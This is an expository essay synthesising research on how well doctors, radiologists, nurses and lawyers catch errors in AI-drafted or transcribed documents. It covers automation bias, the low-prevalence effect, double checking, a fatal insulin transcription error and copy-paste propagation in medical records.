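The doctor already knows the result, so they mentally correct the wrong word as they read. If they notice doing this, they correct the note. Otherwise, they sign it with the error still there, and a colleague who doesn't know the result reads the wrong word as written.

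Cleaner drafts might help the doctor notice the error. When Gibson and colleagues put errors into half of the unrelated sentences in the experiment, literal readings of the one-change sentences fell from 56.1% to 42.7%, so people were more willing to assume a mistake when the surrounding text contained errors. In the example, if the software lost only one "no" in 100,000, the doctor's 91% would drop to 9%. The doctor would then read "new lesions" literally and could notice that it was wrong. But a doctor who only vaguely remembered the scan might believe the draft.

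### Wrong names that fit the context

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know that the man in the story was Noah. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be flawed, but across four such questions, participants still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. When the researchers replaced Moses with Nixon, the effect disappeared.

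*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes these results and reports four new experiments with 914 people. Neither lack of knowledge nor lack of effort was the main reason people missed the errors. In one experiment, people missed the error in 54% of the flawed questions, and in 52% of those for which they could supply the right name. Students who stood to win or lose 30 cents on each answer missed the error in 8.1 of 20 flawed questions on average, compared with 9.6 for students with no money at stake.

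One explanation is that people compare only part of a sentence with what they remember and accept a near match. A doctor could easily accept "hydroxyzine" for "hydralazine" this way, or "cetirizine" for "Cetraben", as in one of the audited scribe notes. The sentence about new lesions also matches the doctor's memory in all but one word. A doctor is more likely to notice an unexpected mention of Prozac, just as people notice Nixon in a question about the Ark. Expertise reduces the illusion, according to earlier research that Speckmann and Unkelbach cite, so doctors may notice wrong drug names more often than students notice wrong names in questions about the Bible.

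### Errors in one's own text

In 1993 Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton reported that students found fewer errors in their own essays than in other people's. A likely reason is that writers know what they meant and read that into the page.

Speckmann and Unkelbach's paper contains an example. In explaining their test of knowledge, they write that participants might recognise that "it was not Noah who took two animals on the Ark", and they then call "Moses" the correct term. They had swapped the two names their paper is about, and the journal published the error.

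The wording of an AI draft is new to the doctor reading it, which should make errors easier to notice, but the doctor knows the content as well as an author would. Daneman and Stainton's result therefore doesn't show whether a doctor would find more errors in an AI draft or in a note they had typed themselves.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it with a simulated baggage check. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

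Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases in that workload then had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic.

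The usual explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. If that were the only cause, and the radiologists could tell cancers from normal tissue equally well in both settings, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10% as misses rose, according to a standard signal-detection calculation. In the clinic, the rate was 20%. Chance could account for some of that gap, since there were only 50 normal mammograms, but the radiologists may also have read less accurately in a busy clinic than in a quiet laboratory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers.

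*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes recent experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. A doctor who signs a note rarely learns whether it was correct, so the effect might be weaker for doctors. Still, they can tell roughly how rare errors are from how seldom they correct one.

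If the effect carries over, better drafts will still mean fewer errors in the record, but the record will improve less than the drafts do. The mammography figures illustrate this. If 500 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and reviewers miss 12% of them, 60 errors get through. If only 10 drafts contain an error and reviewers miss 30%, 3 get through. Errors fall by a factor of 50 in the drafts but only 20 in the record.

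### Attention in long sessions

Attention also declines over time. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

A sentence stays on the screen, unlike a double jump, which is over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between such monitoring tasks and reading medical images. A tired doctor can reread "showed new lesions", but only if something prompts a second look. The decline probably matters more for a lawyer who reads an 80-page contract in one sitting than for a GP who checks one short note after each patient.

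### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

The explanations so far apply whether a person or a machine wrote the text. When readers know that a machine wrote it, they may also check it less or trust it over their own judgement.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, review research on complacency and automation bias. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little, and it arises when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias is the broader term. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who divide the mistakes automation bias causes into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

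The average effect in medicine looks moderate. A 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Individual experiments have produced much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

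| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. Rating a mammogram also takes judgement, so people have more reason to defer than they would over a plain fact, such as whether a report said "no".

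Failing to look and deferring are different failures, though both leave the same wrong word in the record. The physicians who signed dictated notes with the transcriptionist's question marks still in them almost certainly hadn't looked. In the mammography experiment, many radiologists went along with the suggestion even though the evidence was on the screen.

In the MRI example, a doctor might fail to look and sign the note without reading the words "new lesions". Another doctor might read them and remember a clear scan but, after 26 patients, defer to the software as more likely to be right. A hospital could partly distinguish the two cases by recording whether the doctor opened the scan report before signing. If the doctor opened it, read "no new lesions" and still left the note unchanged, more checking time alone would probably not have helped.

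Readers might be more likely to defer to fluent prose, because it sounds confident whether or not it is correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Evidence from professionals

The evidence from professionals is strongest for rare targets and automation bias. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that airport security officers, like radiologists, miss more targets when targets are rare. *Black Box Warning* describes automation bias outside mammography. In the study it discusses, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. A randomised study cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found automation bias among physicians who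 used a language model for diagnosis. But reading a mammogram or heart tracing is very different from reading prose, so findings from them may not apply to checking a document.

The experiments on skipped words, restored sentences and Moses did use language, but their participants were students and members of the public reading isolated sentences or trivia questions, with no patient to remember and no note to sign. Trials in which clinicians review AI drafts come closer to the real task, but counting the errors they miss doesn't show which of these mechanisms is responsible. Researchers could find out by tracking doctors' eyes as they read drafts of consultations they had just held, some with a "no" removed, and then asking them what the scan had shown.

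## How many errors reviewers catch

How many wrong words end up in the record depends on how many the drafts contain and on what share of them the reviewers catch. If the first reviewer catches a share *d*₁ of the errors, the second catches a share *d*₂ of those that are left, and so on, then

$$\text{surviving errors} = \text{initial errors} \times (1-d_1)(1-d_2)\cdots(1-d_n)$$

The formula assumes that reviewers correct every error they find and add none of their own. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors and two reviewers each catch 60% of the errors that reach them. The first leaves 40 errors and the second leaves 16. With only one reviewer, either halving the errors in the drafts or raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% would leave 20.

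The figure of 16 is right only if the second reviewer is as good at finding the errors that the first one missed as at finding errors in general. That is unlikely, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are so obvious that every reviewer catches them, and that any one reviewer catches only 20% of the other 50. Each reviewer still catches 60% of the errors in a fresh draft (50 + 10), but the second now has much less to find:

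| | Obvious errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| After the first reviewer | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| After the second reviewer | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The second reviewer catches 20% of the remaining errors, so 32 survive, twice as many as if all errors were equally hard to see. Neither reviewer influences the other or makes less effort. A third reviewer would reduce the total to about 26, compared with about 6 if all errors were equally hard to see.

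The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on who read the text beforehand. The physicians who signed dictated notes in 2016 caught about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them, but transcriptionists had already removed the easier ones.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty messages

Joshua Biro and colleagues, who also ran the test in which 70% of AI scribe notes contained errors, studied how well doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients. They published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes it, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

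- a misspelled drug name
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent
- a reply that took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

Only the drug name is clearly a single-token error. Outdated vaccination advice can be wrong in just one number, such as an age limit, but correcting the last two replies would require different advice altogether.

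PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error. Only five addressed the ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as properly reviewed would have included these drafts.

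Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use. The researchers suggest that the physicians' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. In practice, an even larger share may be fine, which could make the problem worse. But doctors may read more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the answer. The 33% figure also rests on only four errors, and a different set of four could easily have changed it.

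These differences in catch rate greatly affect how many errors stay in the record. The audit of three AI scribes suggested very roughly 50 to 100 single-word errors in every 1,000 notes. If there are 50, reviewers who catch 33% leave about 33 of them, and reviewers who catch 80% leave 10.

### Radiologists who know they are looking for errors

Radiologists have caught 80% of errors in experiments, although under easier conditions. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) describes a study by Roman Gertz and colleagues at the University Hospital of Cologne. They put 150 errors into 100 radiology reports, added 100 clean reports and asked six radiologists to find the mistakes. The errors included missing words, extra words, misspellings and confusions of left and right. The two senior radiologists caught an average of 89.3%, and the two attending physicians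 and two residents averaged 80.0%. The better of the seniors caught 94.7%, so the other must have caught about 84%.

In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that radiologists at a Wenzhou hospital had made in their ordinary work. Eight people read 100 reports containing 120 errors and 100 reports without any.

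| Readers | Errors found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Two junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Two non-radiologists | 66% | 13% |
| Two non-physicians | 38% | 17% |

Seniority made no difference here, but knowledge of the subject did. The non-physicians missed most of the errors and raised the most false alarms. An office that gives proofreading to its least specialised staff is likely to get similar results, at least for errors that leave the sentence grammatical.

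Radiologists with the same average could miss quite different kinds of errors. One senior radiologist found 53% of the unwanted additions and the other found 89%. The two juniors found 56% and 88% of the omissions. There were only 19 additions and 32 omissions, so chance may explain part of these differences. But if the differences are real, a second reader helps most when they are good at finding the errors the first tends to miss.

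The 80% in both studies is probably close to the best that ordinary reading can achieve. The readers had been asked to find errors and had no other work to do, and half of the reports contained errors. The Wenzhou errors also came from reports that staff had later modified, so somebody had probably noticed most of them already. The researchers left out errors that nobody could confirm without looking at the scan again, such as naming the wrong side throughout a report.

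In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) came closer to normal work by giving readers the scans. One radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CTs, starting either from the usual template, which describes a normal chest, or from a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. Even so, the 30 finished reports that began as AI drafts had about 8 clinically significant errors, and the 29 that began as templates had about 11. Chance could easily explain the difference. The median time per report was 573 seconds with templates and 435 seconds with AI drafts.

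The experiment is decent evidence that a reader who has the source open and has to examine it anyway can correct a faulty draft. But it was very small and didn't give a separate detection rate for the planted errors. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, which would draw attention to an invented tumour but not to one the draft had left out. Four of the researchers worked for the company a2z Radiology AI, including one of its co-founders.

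### Doctors given wrong advice

Several recent trials tested whether doctors reject a language model's advice when it is wrong. Their task differs from proofreading because the errors are whole diagnoses or answers, and the doctors have to use judgement. The trials still show how readily professionals accept fluent text that is wrong.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well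 on the three cases without deliberate errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

The physicians were free to ignore the AI's advice, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them from bad advice.

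In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, in the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times (65%).

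In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This is not a miss rate and can't be compared with the 35% in the dermatology experiment or the other figures, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the suggestion was right or the expert had already been wrong.

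### Whether omissions are harder to catch

*For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, warns, as Biro did, that omissions are especially hard to catch. The experiments only partly support this. The Wenzhou radiologists found 72% to 75% of omissions and 88% to 93% of errors in location, but the two senior ones did no better with wrong wording (74%) than with omissions. The physicians in Biro's experiment caught few omissions and few objective errors, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that they caught the two at about the same rate.

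A missing paragraph is probably much harder to notice than a missing "no", which leaves a false statement on the page that a reader with a good memory can recognise. In a small study described in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians checked AI-written summaries against their sources, looking specifically for important sentences that the summaries had left out, and found about half of them.

Some omissions that survive review are not mistakes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts of emergency discharge notes, which found six omissions. Of the 36 notes that six physicians wrote by hand for the same patients, 21 left out the same item as the AI draft. The paper concludes that these items were mostly unimportant. The audit also found one invented passage, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the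 six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in.

The table sets the main experiments side by side. Only the two studies of radiology reports consist largely of small errors in the text.

| Study | Reviewers | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Four faulty replies out of 18, one with a misspelled drug name | About 33% caught |
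| Gertz and colleagues, in RSNA | 6 radiologists | 150 planted errors, including missing words and wrong sides | 80% to 89% caught |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 radiologists | 120 real errors in reports | 78% to 80% caught |
| Acosta and colleagues | 3 radiology readers | One to three planted errors in half of the drafts | No significant increase in final errors |
| *CARE* | 3 clinicians | Important sentences missing from summaries | About 50% caught |
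| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | Wrong answers from a language model | 65% resisted |
| Trial in Pakistan | 44 physicians | Wrong advice in three of six cases | Score of 73%, against 85% with sound advice |

### Interception of medication errors in hospitals

Hospitals have studied human checking for much longer in the handling of medicines. A doctor orders a drug, someone copies the order, the pharmacy dispenses it and a nurse gives it to the patient. Each person after the doctor can catch mistakes made earlier.

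In a study published in 1995, Lucian Leape, David Bates and colleagues followed this chain in two Boston hospitals, analysing 334 errors that had harmed a patient or could have.

| Where the error arose | Share of all errors | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 39% | 48% |
| Transcription | 12% | 33% |
| Dispensing | 11% | 34% |
| Administration | 38% | 2% |

Whether an error was caught depended heavily on how many people handled the order afterwards. At least two more people handled an order after an ordering error, but staff still caught fewer than half of these errors. They caught almost no errors in giving the drug, because only the patient was left to notice them. Nurses caught 86% of the errors that were caught, mostly without any formal instruction to check the doctor's work.

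These figures come from hospitals that still used paper orders, and they cover every kind of medication error. The true interception rates may have been higher, since a nurse who noticed a wrong dose and had it changed might not have told the researchers. But the pattern also applies to AI drafts. If a doctor misses "80 units" in a referral, a pharmacist may still question it, but if the doctor misses it in take-home instructions, only the patient is left to catch it.

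### Trials of double checking

Many hospitals require two nurses to check each dose of a dangerous drug, but there is little evidence that this works. In a 1992 Australian trial, H. Kruse and colleagues compared wards for older patients where either one nurse or two gave the medicines. The error rate was modestly lower with two nurses, at 2.12 per 1,000 doses compared with 2.98 with one.

Amy Douglass and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised simulator trial with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. They planted two errors, a wrong dose for the patient's weight and a wrong vial. With a single check, 9% of the nurses caught the wrong dose and 54% caught the wrong vial. With a double check, 100% caught the wrong vial but only 33% caught the wrong dose, and the improvement from 9% to 33% could have been due to chance. Nurses could spot the wrong vial by glancing at the label and the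 order, but they had to recalculate the dose to find that error.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses carried out some form of complete double check for more than 93% of them, but the error rate was not significantly lower than for the doses that lacked one. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check they have decided to make themselves, or perhaps careful nurses both check more and make fewer mistakes. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

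A 2012 systematic review by Zayed Alsulami and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether double checking reduces errors. A 2020 systematic review by Alain Koyama and colleagues covered 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double checking, one found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies tested whether double checking reduced harm to patients.

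### Why a second check is rarely independent

Westbrook's team also found that only 1% of the required double checks were independent, meaning the second nurse worked out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In 92.5% of cases the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "that's five milligrams of morphine, isn't it?" To catch an error, the second nurse then had to disagree with a colleague instead of working out the dose independently.

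The same thing happens whenever someone reviews a document that a colleague has approved. A partner in a law firm may read a trusted associate's brief a little less closely because the associate considers it finished, and the associate may have read it a little less closely because the partner would read it too.

A second person doesn't necessarily protect against automation bias. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft, alone or in crews of two, with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The crews were as likely as the solo pilots to miss problems that the aid didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Warning the students about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but had no effect on how often they missed unreported problems.

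With AI drafts, the biggest obstacle to independence between reviewers is probably that they read the same text. If the note has lost the "null" from "null demyelination", the detection rate might be close to zero even if ten doctors read it, because the error is obvious only to someone who compares the note with the test result.

ISMP still recommends independent double checks for selected high-risk drugs. It cites research in which people found about 95% of the mistakes when they checked someone else's work. Westbrook's results don't contradict that figure, because almost none of the checks she observed were independent. But her results suggest that requiring two signatures will mostly produce weaker checks that aren't independent.

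### Reviewers who correct a great deal

The professional transcriptionists who worked on dictated notes in 2016 removed about 91% of the clinically significant errors. They had the recording, correcting the text was their whole job, and the drafts had so many errors that they had good reason to stay alert. A doctor who checks an AI draft usually has none of these advantages.

Some doctors also edit heavily, but much of this editing probably has nothing to do with wrong words. One physician in the pilot reported by Taylor changed 69.3% of the words on average. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 41% of users corrected nearly all their drafts, but when asked about errors, 44% said they found them in 10% to 30% of the documentation, which was the most common answer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor.

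Patient messages also seem to need a lot of rewriting. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, in which researchers compared AI drafts with the replies that doctors wanted to send. In one case, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, but they estimated the amount of editing from differences between the texts and have not yet measured how long it takes. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

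The final document may be better with an AI draft even if the reviewer misses some of its errors, because doctors also make mistakes when they write from scratch. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways. Other surgeons from the group rated the answers without knowing how each had been produced. They marked as harmful 14 answers that surgeons had written unaided, 7 that surgeons had produced by editing an AI draft directly, and 5 that surgeons had produced by telling the model what to change. AI-assisted answers also scored higher for accuracy and completeness. The questions were routine and the model's drafts were mostly right, so the surgeons had few errors to find.

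Several of the errors the surgeons did find were single words or numbers. The model answered "No" when asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation, and one surgeon changed this to "Yes". Another corrected advice to fast for six hours, since two hours are enough for an operation under local anaesthetic. But when a draft told patients they could wash their hair after one week, a surgeon who would have said two weeks left it alone because it was "not completely wrong". Better proofreading would have made no difference there, because he had already noticed the number.

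### Time, the recording and a specific task

The surgeons spent an average of 28 seconds on a draft they could edit directly and 52 seconds on an answer they wrote themselves. Nearly all of the saving came from drafts they didn't change. They edited only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took about 50 seconds each, about as long as writing an answer. They spent roughly 21 seconds on each of the others. The drafts were about 60 words long, so that was enough time to read one once at a normal pace but hardly any time to look something up. A manager who judges an AI tool by the minutes it saves is therefore rewarding staff, in part, for leaving drafts as they are.

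*For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft of a clinical note. At that pace, a GP with sixteen drafts a day would spend 72 minutes editing them. Few GPs have that much spare time, so they will review some drafts much more quickly.

Extra time helps a reviewer who would use it to check something, but there is less evidence on how much it helps. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up a correct judgement about as often with time pressure as without it. Time pressure seemed to make their estimates worse when they followed bad advice. The numbers were too small for a statistical test, but they fit the earlier finding that people can look straight at an error and not see it.

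Reviewers usually need the source to check a draft. Transcriptionists listened to the recording again, and Acosta's readers had the scan in front of them. The physicians in Biro's experiment had the patient's message and could have recognised the ketoacidosis from it, but most did not. Having the source is therefore not enough if the reviewer has no particular reason to compare it with the draft.

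A source can even make a wrong answer more convincing. When the dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues judged that none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source did, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. These were the physicians' own judgements, so some may have found a source convincing because they had already accepted the model's answer. Still, the result is relevant to AI scribes that link each sentence of a note to the transcript. If the speech recogniser got a drug name wrong, the link will lead to the same wrong name and give the doctor one more reason to accept it, a problem that a link to the audio would avoid.

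The remaining difference between good and poor review is how specific the task is. The radiologists who caught about 80% of errors were told to look for errors and knew what kinds to expect. Biro's physicians checked drafts only as part of answering messages. The two groups read different texts with different errors, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But a narrow question such as "Does each dose match the order?" has a definite answer, while a doctor can answer "Is this note all right?" after a quick glance.

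In *CARE*, software showed clinicians the source passages that a summary might have missed, and the share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. The researchers counted an omission as covered if either the clinician or the software had pointed it out, whether or not the clinician acted on it. They didn't record which suggestions the clinicians accepted, and nobody scored the edited summaries. The clinicians could therefore have corrected at most 79.0% of the omissions, and may have corrected far fewer. They also co-wrote the paper.

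Hospitals that already use AI scribes could answer many of these questions, but *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors, points out that studies of scribes in real use focus on time saved and the burden on staff. These studies don't show whether clinicians catch the errors, or even whether they read the notes.

### Tests of lawyers

Two studies address related questions, but neither measures how many wrong words lawyers catch. Many lawyers would expect to catch more than a doctor does at the end of a clinic, because proofreading is part of their work.

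In 2018 LawGeex, which sold contract-review software, had 20 experienced American lawyers look for a set list of legal issues in five non-disclosure agreements. The lawyers averaged 85% accuracy and the software 94%. The lawyers scored about the same as the radiologists, who also knew what they were looking for. But recognising that a contract contains a time limit is a different task from noticing that the limit should be five years, not two. To notice that error, the lawyers would have needed the terms the parties had agreed, just as someone checking a medical note needs the recording of the consultation.

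Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students complete realistic legal tasks with and without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview produced deeper analysis but handed in some work containing hallucinations. Those who used Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources, handed in about as many hallucinations as students who worked without AI. The researchers counted errors in the finished work, not the drafts, so their results don't give a detection rate. The students who used Vincent AI may have caught more errors or had fewer to catch.

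A legal version of Biro's experiment would need to give lawyers drafts with planted errors, such as "lessee" for "lessor" or a missing "not", along with the agreed terms or the judgment quoted. It should also record whether the lawyers opened those sources. A lawyer can often spot a swapped "lessor" and "lessee" from the rest of the contract, because the other clauses show which party owns the building. A wrong notice period usually leaves no such clue, so even a careful lawyer who reads only the contract will probably miss it.

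## How an error spreads through medical records

Once a document is in the record, later readers treat it as a source. They copy from it, act on it and check other documents against it, so one wrong word can end up in several documents that all agree. The best-known example predates AI scribes.

### Eight units of insulin

In March 2008 Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with lifelong diabetes, left Thomas Hospital in Fairhope, Alabama, for a rehabilitation facility after treatment for a clogged dialysis port. Her doctor had prescribed 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin, but the facility gave her 80. She went into cardiac arrest, never regained consciousness and died eight days later.

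Rubin, Russell and Cohn (2013), in *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, trace the fatal dose to a discharge summary dictated by the patient's doctor. The hospital sent its dictation to an American company, which used two subcontractors in India, and the summary came back with "80" instead of "8". The correct dose was on another form, but the records department was scanning that form when a nurse needed it for the patient's transfer. So the nurse copied the dose from the unsigned summary onto an order form the doctor had already signed.

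| Point in the chain | What could have stopped the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Replaying the recording | The transcript had "80" |
| Quality review in Mumbai and Atlanta | Comparing the text with the recording | Nobody did it, according to the family's lawyer |
| Doctor's signature | Reading the summary before anyone used it | The hospital used the summary unsigned |
| Transfer paperwork | The form with the correct dose | The form was away for scanning |
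| Writing the order | A call to the doctor or a pharmacist | The nurse did not question the dose |
| Giving the insulin | Asking the patient her usual dose, or calling the hospital | Nobody at the facility questioned the order |

The "80" had been in a draft that nobody had approved, and the nurse's copying made it look like part of a doctor's order. The rehabilitation facility also received the discharge summary, but a careful reader who compared the two documents could have found that they matched, because the nurse had copied the number from one to the other.

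Published accounts disagree about whether a machine was involved. The Joint Commission's *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2015) describes the case as speech recognition followed by human editing. The family's lawyer, quoted in Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*, said a transcriptionist misheard the doctor. Either way, everything after the transcript would have happened the same way.

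In December 2012 a jury in Baldwin County awarded the family $140 million, twice what their lawyer had suggested. Business Alabama lists the case as Estate of Juno v. Thomas Hospital, and Rubin and colleagues give the citation 2012 WL 6642470 (Ala. Cir. Ct.). Alabama allows only punitive damages for a wrongful death, so the sum reflects the jury's view of the defendants' conduct. The jury had heard that outsourcing saved the hospital about two cents per line of text. AP's *Alabama Hospital Pays Damages for Patient Death* (2012) reports that a hospital administrator called the verdict excessive. The hospital and two of the companies later settled confidentially, and the third company did not contest the verdict, so the amount actually paid may not have been $140 million. *Transcription Outsourcing Leads to Woman's Death, $140M Settlement* reports that neither the doctor nor the rehabilitation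 facility was found at fault.

Birmingham Medical News' *Legal Perils of Problematic Transcription* (2013) mentions that the transcript contained three critical errors. The other two get little attention in the published accounts, presumably because neither caused a death.

### Copying notes forward

The nurse copied the dose only once, by hand. In an electronic record, a doctor can copy a whole note in a second or two, and many hospital doctors start each day's note from a copy of the previous day's.

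In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) measured how much text staff repeated in 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had appeared earlier in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. Of that, 54.1% came from the same author and the rest from someone else.

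The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of this rise may be due to the method, because the collection began in January 2015 and notes from that year had fewer earlier notes to match. The method also counts shared templates as duplication and misses paraphrased text.

Most repeated text is presumably correct. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in it in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, using 173 notes written by junior doctors in an American intensive care unit. One reviewer compared the copied text with drug charts, signed orders and scan reports, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). About three fifths were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. The other 201, slightly more than one per note, were statements that were wrong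 or out of date. The paper gives no count of how many of these could have been corrected by changing one word.

Some of the copied statements were true when first written but had since become outdated. One note contained "No new imaging", copied from two days before, although the patient had received two X-rays since then to check the position of tubes. Another contained a statement that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, when they had already restarted it. In 18 notes, the entire physical examination came from another author.

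Copied text made up 42% of the junior doctors' notes in 2017 and 56% in 2022. These figures come from the record software's log of what authors typed and what they pasted, so they are better evidence of a rise than the Penn figures. However, they come from a single unit, and the senior doctors there copied no more in 2022 than in 2017.

A rough calculation shows how quickly copies build up. Suppose a patient stays in hospital for 14 days and the first day's note contains a wrong word. Each day the author copies the previous note and has a 10% chance of noticing the error and removing it. The expected number of notes with the error is

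$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{13} = \frac{1-0.9^{14}}{1-0.9} \approx 7.7$$

The 10% is an assumption, and it may be too high for later authors, who know less about what happened on the first day. Even if somebody removes the error on day 8, the seven earlier notes still contain it. A doctor who takes over on day 9 and wants a full history may well copy that history from the admission note and reintroduce the error.

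In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), clinicians admitted that they sometimes forgot to update text they had copied, especially when they were busy. Grattan and colleagues note that many doctors still think the benefits of copying outweigh the risks. Steinkamp and colleagues defend copying as a rational response to software that requires a new document for every visit and every author, because an important fact disappears from view unless someone copies it into the latest note.

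### Lists, letters and billing codes

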